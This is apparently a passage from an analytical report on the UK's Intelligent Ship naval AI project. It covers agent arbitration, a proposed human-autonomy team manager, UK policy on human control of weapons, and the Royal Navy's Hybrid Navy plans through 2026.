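CIAO, Decision Lab's arbitrator, learnt through reinforcement learning how to settle such conflicts. In Phase 2 the IRIS display showed officers CIAO's arbitration between SYCOIEA and TacNav. Neither of Dstl's accounts gives the reward that CIAO learnt to maximise. Like the weights in the table, that reward determines how much safety the system will give up for a better shot.

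In Phase 3 the team considered four kinds of technique and assessed them for explainability, speed and the complexity of the decision. Tate and Cooke define the techniques but do not publish the scores, so the comparison below is based on the techniques' general properties.

| Technique | How it would choose a heading | Explainability | Speed | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Follows priorities that experts wrote in advance | High, because an officer can read the rule | Very fast | Struggles with situations the experts did not foresee |
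| Optimisation | Searches for the heading with the best score | Good if officers can see the weights and limits | Slower as the options multiply | Handles many constraints if designers can express the aims as numbers |
| Reinforcement learning | Applies what it learnt from rewards in simulated runs | Usually low | Slow to train, fast to use | Can learn long sequences of choices, but may fail outside its training |
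| Bayesian methods | Combines prior beliefs with new data to estimate the likely results | Fairly good, because officers can inspect the probabilities | Slower for large models | Suits uncertain information, but needs sound starting estimates |

Tate and Cooke matched techniques to each area and level of decision because no single technique suits them all. A fixed rule might be best for collision avoidance, where officers know the regulations and must be able to justify a turn. A Bayesian method would suit judging whether an unclear radar contact is hostile. For many tasks, Tate and Cooke expect ordinary rules or human intervention to remain sufficient and cheaper.

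They also proposed several arbitrators in layers. A navigation arbitrator could choose between the courses of two navigation agents. A higher arbitrator would then rank courses of action against wider limits, such as available power. The layers keep each problem small but can also filter out good options. If the navigation arbitrator passes on only its safest course, the higher one will never receive a slightly less safe course that would have given the weapon a clear shot.

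### The proposed manager for the team

When there are several arbitrators, something has to coordinate them. Tate and Cooke considered giving this job to the highest arbitrator and combined the idea with a "HAT manager", a software teammate for the whole human-autonomy team. The manager would divide tasks between people and agents, coordinate their timing and priorities, and adapt the team to new circumstances. It would also apply ethical and policy limits and help people stay aware and in control, reason, and judge how far to trust each agent. Tate and Cooke present it as a design concept and report no test of it.

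Such a manager would hold considerable authority even if it never fired a weapon or turned the ship. It would take a decision away from officers whenever it assigned a task to an agent, and it would limit their choices if it ranked five courses of action and showed only the top two. An officer might approve every action and still have little influence over what the ship did, particularly under time pressure, when people tend to take the first reasonable option.

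Tate and Cooke's designs offer a partial answer, since they would let officers "drill down" from a recommendation to the reasons behind it. That helps only if an officer has time to look and the system has kept the rejected options. A commander could keep more control by setting the priorities and the limits on task allocation before the action begins, and by requiring the manager to flag any close result. In the heading example, one point separated the best two options under either set of weights, which an officer would want to know before accepting the top one.

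### UK policy and the limits of delegation

Tate and Cooke cite UK policy as a reason for keeping people involved but do not name the policy. The main text at the time was the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* of June 2022, which calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean real-time supervision or limits that people set on the system in advance. The policy therefore rules out a weapon with no human involvement but does not specify which of the framework's three categories a given air-defence decision belongs in. JSP 936, the ministry's directive on dependable AI from November 2024, added rules on how defence organisations must manage AI risks and assign responsibility for them.

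The argument for faster delegation is that the time for decisions is shrinking, so an officer who has to approve every step may leave the ship undefended. DASA listed a higher tempo among the project's objectives. Rolls-Royce had a further reason to give ACE full authority, because an uncrewed vessel has no engineer aboard to consult.

A House of Lords committee argued for firmer control in *Proceed with Caution*, its December 2023 report on AI in weapon systems. It said that human control over the use of such weapons is essential for moral responsibility and compliance with the law. It also asked the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, arguing that policy is hard to make without one. The government declined in its February 2024 reply.

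These positions conflict more over responding to a missile seconds away than over ACE starting a generator. In the missile case, the committee's concern and Dstl's can both be met only if limits that an officer sets before the engagement count as real control. That depends on how narrow the limits are, how well the officer understands them and whether the situation still matches the one the officer set them for. The project's published evidence does not test any of these conditions.

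Dstl later studied the willingness to delegate in military medicine. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, describes a trial with the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. The trial examined whether medics are more willing to hand over triage, the ranking of casualties for treatment, to a decision-maker who shares their priorities. The scenarios had no correct answer. For example, a medic might have to choose between an attacker and a victim, or decide whether to favour someone from a similar military background.

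The researchers first recorded each participant's priorities in desktop exercises and then in virtual reality. They used AI to imitate a lead medic whose priorities either matched the participant's or did not. Participants reviewed the medic's decisions and said whether they would delegate to the medic, and learnt only afterwards that it was an AI. Dstl has not reported whether matching priorities made participants more willing to delegate. Concealing the AI kept attitudes to AI from distorting the comparison, but it meant that the trial measured trust in a supposed human colleague, whereas a warfare officer would know that the adviser was a machine.

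## Links to Royal Navy autonomy plans up to 2026

The Royal Navy's plans in 2026 share several aims with Intelligent Ship, including faster decisions, networks that join many sensors and weapons, and people working alongside machines. Other navies and companies have the same aims, so the resemblance does not show that the project influenced the plans. Documents that explicitly link the two are better evidence.

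### Documented links

Programme NELSON, the Navy's data and AI effort, was a named partner of the project in 2020. The partnership gave Dstl a contact inside the Navy but does not show that the Navy adopted any of the results.

Tate and Cooke report that the PeDRO study of automation and ship design informed further funding by BMT for a project called Highly Autonomous Warships Technologies. They also cite a 2023 BMT white paper on a Large Uncrewed Surface Vessel, but do not claim that PeDRO shaped that design.

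In 2024 Dstl was upgrading Command Lab, the site of the Phase 2 trials, into a Maritime Experimentation Laboratory. DASA had required the Phase 3 team to install its final system in Command Lab so that Dstl could keep using it after the contract. Tate and Cooke say that ISAIN was set up for experiments and not optimised for deployment. It would therefore be much easier to reuse in a laboratory than to put on a ship.

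DASA also expected some findings to inform the design guides and "biscuit books" (short introductory guides) of Dstl's separate Human Autonomy Teaming project. This influence would be hard to trace, because a designer could follow a guide without knowing where its advice came from. DASA had planned to help Dstl and the Phase 3 team find later uses for the work. But it closed on 2 February 2026 after merging into a new agency, UK Defence Innovation, according to its government record, *Defence and Security Accelerator*.

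### SYCOIEA and STARTLE at sea

In May 2021 the Navy tried SYCOIEA, a threat-assessment aid in the Phase 2 network, on the destroyer HMS Dragon and the frigate HMS Lancaster. It ran with STARTLE, an application from Roke that monitors the aircraft and missiles around a ship. Dstl's Above Water Systems programme led the work, rather than Intelligent Ship.

The trial was part of Formidable Shield, a three-week missile-defence exercise off Scotland with more than 15 ships from ten countries, and included a live supersonic missile threat. According to the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence used at sea for first time*, STARTLE gave the operations room live alerts and recommendations, and SYCOIEA then identified the nearest threat and advised on how to deal with it. Both worked alongside the ships' existing radar and combat management systems. HMS Lancaster's weapon engineer officer called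 the result "truly impressive".

The government published this account on 29 May, before the exercise ended on 3 June, and included no measurements. It does not report how much warning time the tools gained, how many false alarms they raised or whether officers followed their advice. It also does not compare the crew with one working without the tools.

The trial showed that AI tools could run with real naval equipment during a live exercise, which Intelligent Ship's laboratory trials could not. However, it tested only two linked tools within air defence. It did not test ISAIN, arbitration between agents, or the links from air defence to navigation, propulsion and damage control that made Intelligent Ship distinctive. It took place before the final Phase 2 event, so it cannot have resulted from it.

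### The end of the Type 83 destroyer

In the Phase 3 call, DASA gave the Future Air Dominance System (FADS) as an example of a future C2 system whose design the project could inform. According to *Professor Peter Lee writes for the Conversation*, the Type 83 destroyer would have operated as part of FADS and replaced the Type 45 from around 2035. Early reports described a ship with a very small crew, 145 to 165 metres long and displacing 6,000 to 10,000 tonnes.

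Scott (2026) reported in *UK DIP 2026* that the Ministry of Defence cancelled the Type 83 on 29 June 2026. General Sir Gwyn Jenkins, the First Sea Lord and head of the Royal Navy, had already argued against the thinking behind such ships, telling the London defence think tank RUSI that the Navy must stop believing it needs "ever more expensive and larger platforms" (UK government, *First Sea Lord speech at RUSI*).

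Jenkins later gave more detail to the Council on Geostrategy, another think tank. *The Bridge to the Hybrid Navy* (Gough, 2026) reports him saying that the Type 83 would have been ten metres longer and a couple of thousand tonnes heavier, needed another hundred people and cost several billion pounds more. The extra hundred people are hard to reconcile with early reports of a very small crew. The design may have grown, or Jenkins may have been describing a different version.

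Under the Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), a group of vessels called the Hybrid Navy Maritime Air Defence system will replace the Type 45. The system is expected to enter service from the early 2030s. Its central vessel is a crewed warship, the Common Combat Vessel, which the plan describes as the "central brain" of the system. The table lists this ship and the uncrewed vessels planned for the wider fleet.

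| Vessel | Crew aboard | Main role | Part of the air defence system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Combat Vessel | Yes | Connects and controls the uncrewed vessels | Yes |
| Type 91 | No | Carries missiles | Yes |
| Type 92 | No | Listens and searches underwater | No |
| Type 93 | No | Extra-large underwater vehicle | No |
| Type 94 | No | Carries radar | Yes |

The ministry intends to build at least six Common Combat Vessels between 2030 and 2035. The Type 45s are due to start retiring in 2035. All six should be gone by the end of 2038, according to Reuters' *UK Scraps Plans To Replace Destroyers With Focus On Drone Warships* (2026). Gough reports that the Navy is studying whether to keep them longer, partly because their current upgrades will not be fully in service across the class until autumn 2032.

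FADS does not appear in the plan's maritime chapter, so it is unclear how much of that programme's design work will carry over. The Navy still needs the air defence that the Phase 3 team studied, but the ship that DASA had in mind is no longer planned. The new money allows the ministry's procurement group "to commence the design work", according to the Ministry of Defence's *At least six new air defence warships to defend UK waters*, so the Common Combat Vessel's operations room is probably far from settled. There may therefore still be time to use the project's advice about designing the command team early.

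### From one ship to a distributed force

In September 2025 Jenkins described the future Navy as a "dispersed but digitally-connected array" of crewed, uncrewed and autonomous vessels (MercoPress, 2025). The Intelligent Ship tests had instead put all the officers and agents of one simulated ship in a single laboratory. This was a reasonable model of a single warship, where cables connect the command team to the sensors and weapons.

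In Gough's example of how the new force could differ, a Type 94 detects an incoming missile, an officer on the crewed ship tens of miles away decides to engage it, and a Type 91 elsewhere carries the interceptor. Each step depends on a link that an enemy could jam, or that the force might switch off to avoid detection. Gough therefore asks how much authority each vessel should keep when it loses contact.

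This complicates the Phase 3 problem of changing the level of automation. Tate and Cooke wanted officers to be aware of every change, but a failed link could force one without warning. The officer might then not know what the distant vessel was doing, and the vessel could not query the officer.

ISAIN's Phase 2 software automatically confirmed or vetoed an agent's output if an officer did not respond within a set time. A similar timer on a Type 91 would apply the same default whether the officer was slow or the link was broken. The vessel would hold its fire while a missile approached if the default was a veto, or might fire using information several minutes old if it was approval. The commander could set limits in advance, but would also have to decide how long they remained valid after contact was lost.

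Arbitration would also involve more choices. A single ship may have to turn before it can fire, but a commander with several missile vessels could keep one on course and fire from another. The arbitrator would have to compare the vessels' positions, remaining missiles and communication links as well as their headings. DASA's 2023 call had already listed "distributed maritime forces" among the possible users, but the published trials covered only one ship's command team.

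Damage control changes even more. IBIS ranked repairs on the assumption that a crew could carry them out, but a Type 91 would have no crew to reset a fuse or patch a pipe. The vessel would need spare systems and machinery that software can operate, so the PeDRO warning about the cost of such machinery matters more.

According to Gough, Jenkins considers building large uncrewed vessels less of a technical challenge than making them navigate within the regulations, keeping data networks working in difficult conditions, and running equipment reliably without sailors to repair it. TacNav and ISAIN dealt with parts of the navigation and network problems. However, any navy building these vessels would face the same problems, and Dstl has other relevant research. Dstl's *Robotics and autonomous systems* describes a series of uncrewed test boats, including MADFOX, which the Navy has used for trials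 in the Arctic and elsewhere. This account documents a path from Dstl research to the Navy but does not mention Intelligent Ship.

The Common Combat Vessel will still have its own officers, engines and limited electrical power, so some of the single-ship work remains relevant. Tate and Cooke suggest "tactical energy management", which would combine information about power, navigation and the condition of the ship's systems. A commander could use it to check whether the ship had enough power to fire a laser weapon and maintain speed. They also warn that spreading decisions across more places strains network capacity. Each vessel would have to process more of its own data and send only what the others needed.

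### The Hybrid Navy in December 2026

Most of the Hybrid Navy is still a plan. The ministry has allocated £1.5bn to it over the four financial years to 2029–30. At least £1.3bn of this is for the new vessels, and almost £240m is for uncrewed aircraft to fly from the carriers. The ministry aims to have the first large autonomous vessels in service by 2030, including a prototype missile vessel.

Three programmes, Atlantic Bastion, Atlantic Shield and Atlantic Strike, set out how the force would operate in the Atlantic. Atlantic Bastion, launched in December 2025, combines frigates and patrol aircraft with uncrewed vessels to find and track Russian submarines, and uses AI to help analyse underwater sound. Atlantic Shield is a plan to protect important sea routes with crewed and uncrewed systems. The ministry says all three programmes are meant to counter Russian activity in the North Atlantic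 and High North, protect undersea infrastructure and strengthen NATO's deterrence.

FPRI's *The Hybrid Navy and the United Kingdom's Defence Investment Plan* (2026) describes the £1.5bn for Atlantic Bastion as additional to the £1.5bn for the Hybrid Navy. The Defence Investment Plan's table of maritime spending has no separate line for Atlantic Bastion, so the two sums may overlap.

The Maritime Fighting Web, the planned network between the vessels, is the part of the new force that most resembles ISAIN. It will form the naval end of the Digital Targeting Web, a £1.8bn project to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the armed forces. The plan's maritime chapter does not mention ISAIN, the agents or Intelligent Ship. A network that connects moving ships under attack needs security and protection against lost links, which were not priorities for ISAIN.

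The plan's list of AI investments includes £80m for tools to help Army commanders make decisions and £20m for processing underwater surveillance data. It lists no similar investment for naval command teams, although the ministry expects to use AI in both the Maritime Fighting Web and the Hybrid Navy. Some of the plan's funding may therefore pay for decision aids like those Dstl tested, but the published figures do not show how much.

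Dstl helped develop the Hybrid Navy concept. In a case study of that work, it describes a three-month programme of analysis in late 2025, carried out in response to a 100-day challenge from the First Sea Lord. Its analysts used expert workshops, tabletop exercises and modelling to study sensing, decision-making and communications across the force. Dstl does not mention Intelligent Ship in the case study. Staff may have brought lessons from the earlier project, but Dstl does not claim this, and the methods it lists do not include trials with ISAIN or its agents.

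*Royal Navy commissions its first autonomous squadron* (Allison, 2026) reports that the Navy commissioned the 1st Autonomous Squadron in Portsmouth on 5 November 2026. The squadron is starting with smaller boats, Rattler training vessels and Kraken K3 Scouts, and has two watches so that it can operate around the clock. At the ceremony, operators steered boats around the harbour from a control hub. The squadron replaces Project Beehive, the Navy's initial programme to buy and try out autonomous boats.

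The squadron has about 180 people, as many as a Type 23 frigate. Removing crews from vessels can therefore still leave many jobs ashore, which supports Dstl's decision not to make a smaller crew the aim of Intelligent Ship. The squadron will also bring new vessels into the fleet, so its size does not show how many people each boat needs.

In September 2026, defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that the ministry was still working with the Defence Maritime Regulator on how to regulate and classify uncrewed surface vessels (Allison, 2026, *Rules for Navy uncrewed surface vessels make progress*). Existing defence maritime regulations cover the systems the Navy already operates. It will be harder to regulate larger vessels, such as a Type 91 that carries missiles and shares busy waters with merchant ships.

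John Healey resigned as defence secretary in June 2026 after disagreements over the investment plan. Dan Jarvis published the plan, and Wes Streeting held the post by November, when the Navy was still citing the £1.5bn figure.

### How AI has changed since the project ended

In their 2024 paper, Tate and Cooke described AI as good at specific tasks but less advanced at general reasoning and at giving the explanations that defence needs. As this would suggest, each of the project's agents handled a narrow area, and KNOT needed a purpose-built language model just to read naval orders.

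The description of general reasoning is out of date. General-purpose AI models can now write and test software, read free text and carry out tasks with many steps. In its 2026 plan, the Ministry of Defence expects to use "agentic AI", meaning AI that carries out tasks with little supervision, in its business operations. The plan also allocates £100m over four years to Taskforce RAID, a unit announced in June 2026, whose four areas of work include building AI into military planning.

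AI agents would help a project like Intelligent Ship most directly in building a system like ISAIN. They could write many of the converters between data formats that CGI's engineers needed, and could help produce a second or third agent for areas where Phase 2 had only one. A general-purpose model could probably also read free-text orders without the special training that KNOT required. It might also manage the mission as a whole, which no Phase 2 agent did. Success at writing software would not show how well it could manage a mission in battle, where the problem changes by the second.

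To trust even a more capable agent, an officer needs to know when it is unsure. Language models can give a wrong answer as confidently as a right one. A confident guess about whether an aircraft is hostile could do more harm than the missing answers that troubled officers in Phase 2, because the officer would have no obvious reason to question it.

Developers also need realistic data, which better models do not supply. The project's experiments used none, and Tate and Cooke warn that sensors on real ships produce very noisy data and were often not designed to feed AI. Newer AI can generate more simulated scenarios, but developers still need recordings from ships to check whether those scenarios are accurate.

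Assurance may become harder because a general-purpose agent can respond to a much wider range of situations, and in many more ways, than a narrow tool such as TacNav, which engineers can test against a defined set of navigation problems. Large models also need a lot of computing power, which the ministry describes in its plan as "a critical limiting factor". A ship that has lost its communications links could use only the models that run on its own hardware.

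The more capable an agent is, the stronger the case for letting it act when time is short, but the ministry must still decide which actions it may take and who is responsible for them. The 2026 plan promises a new strategic approach to AI, along with policy frameworks for its dependable and responsible use.
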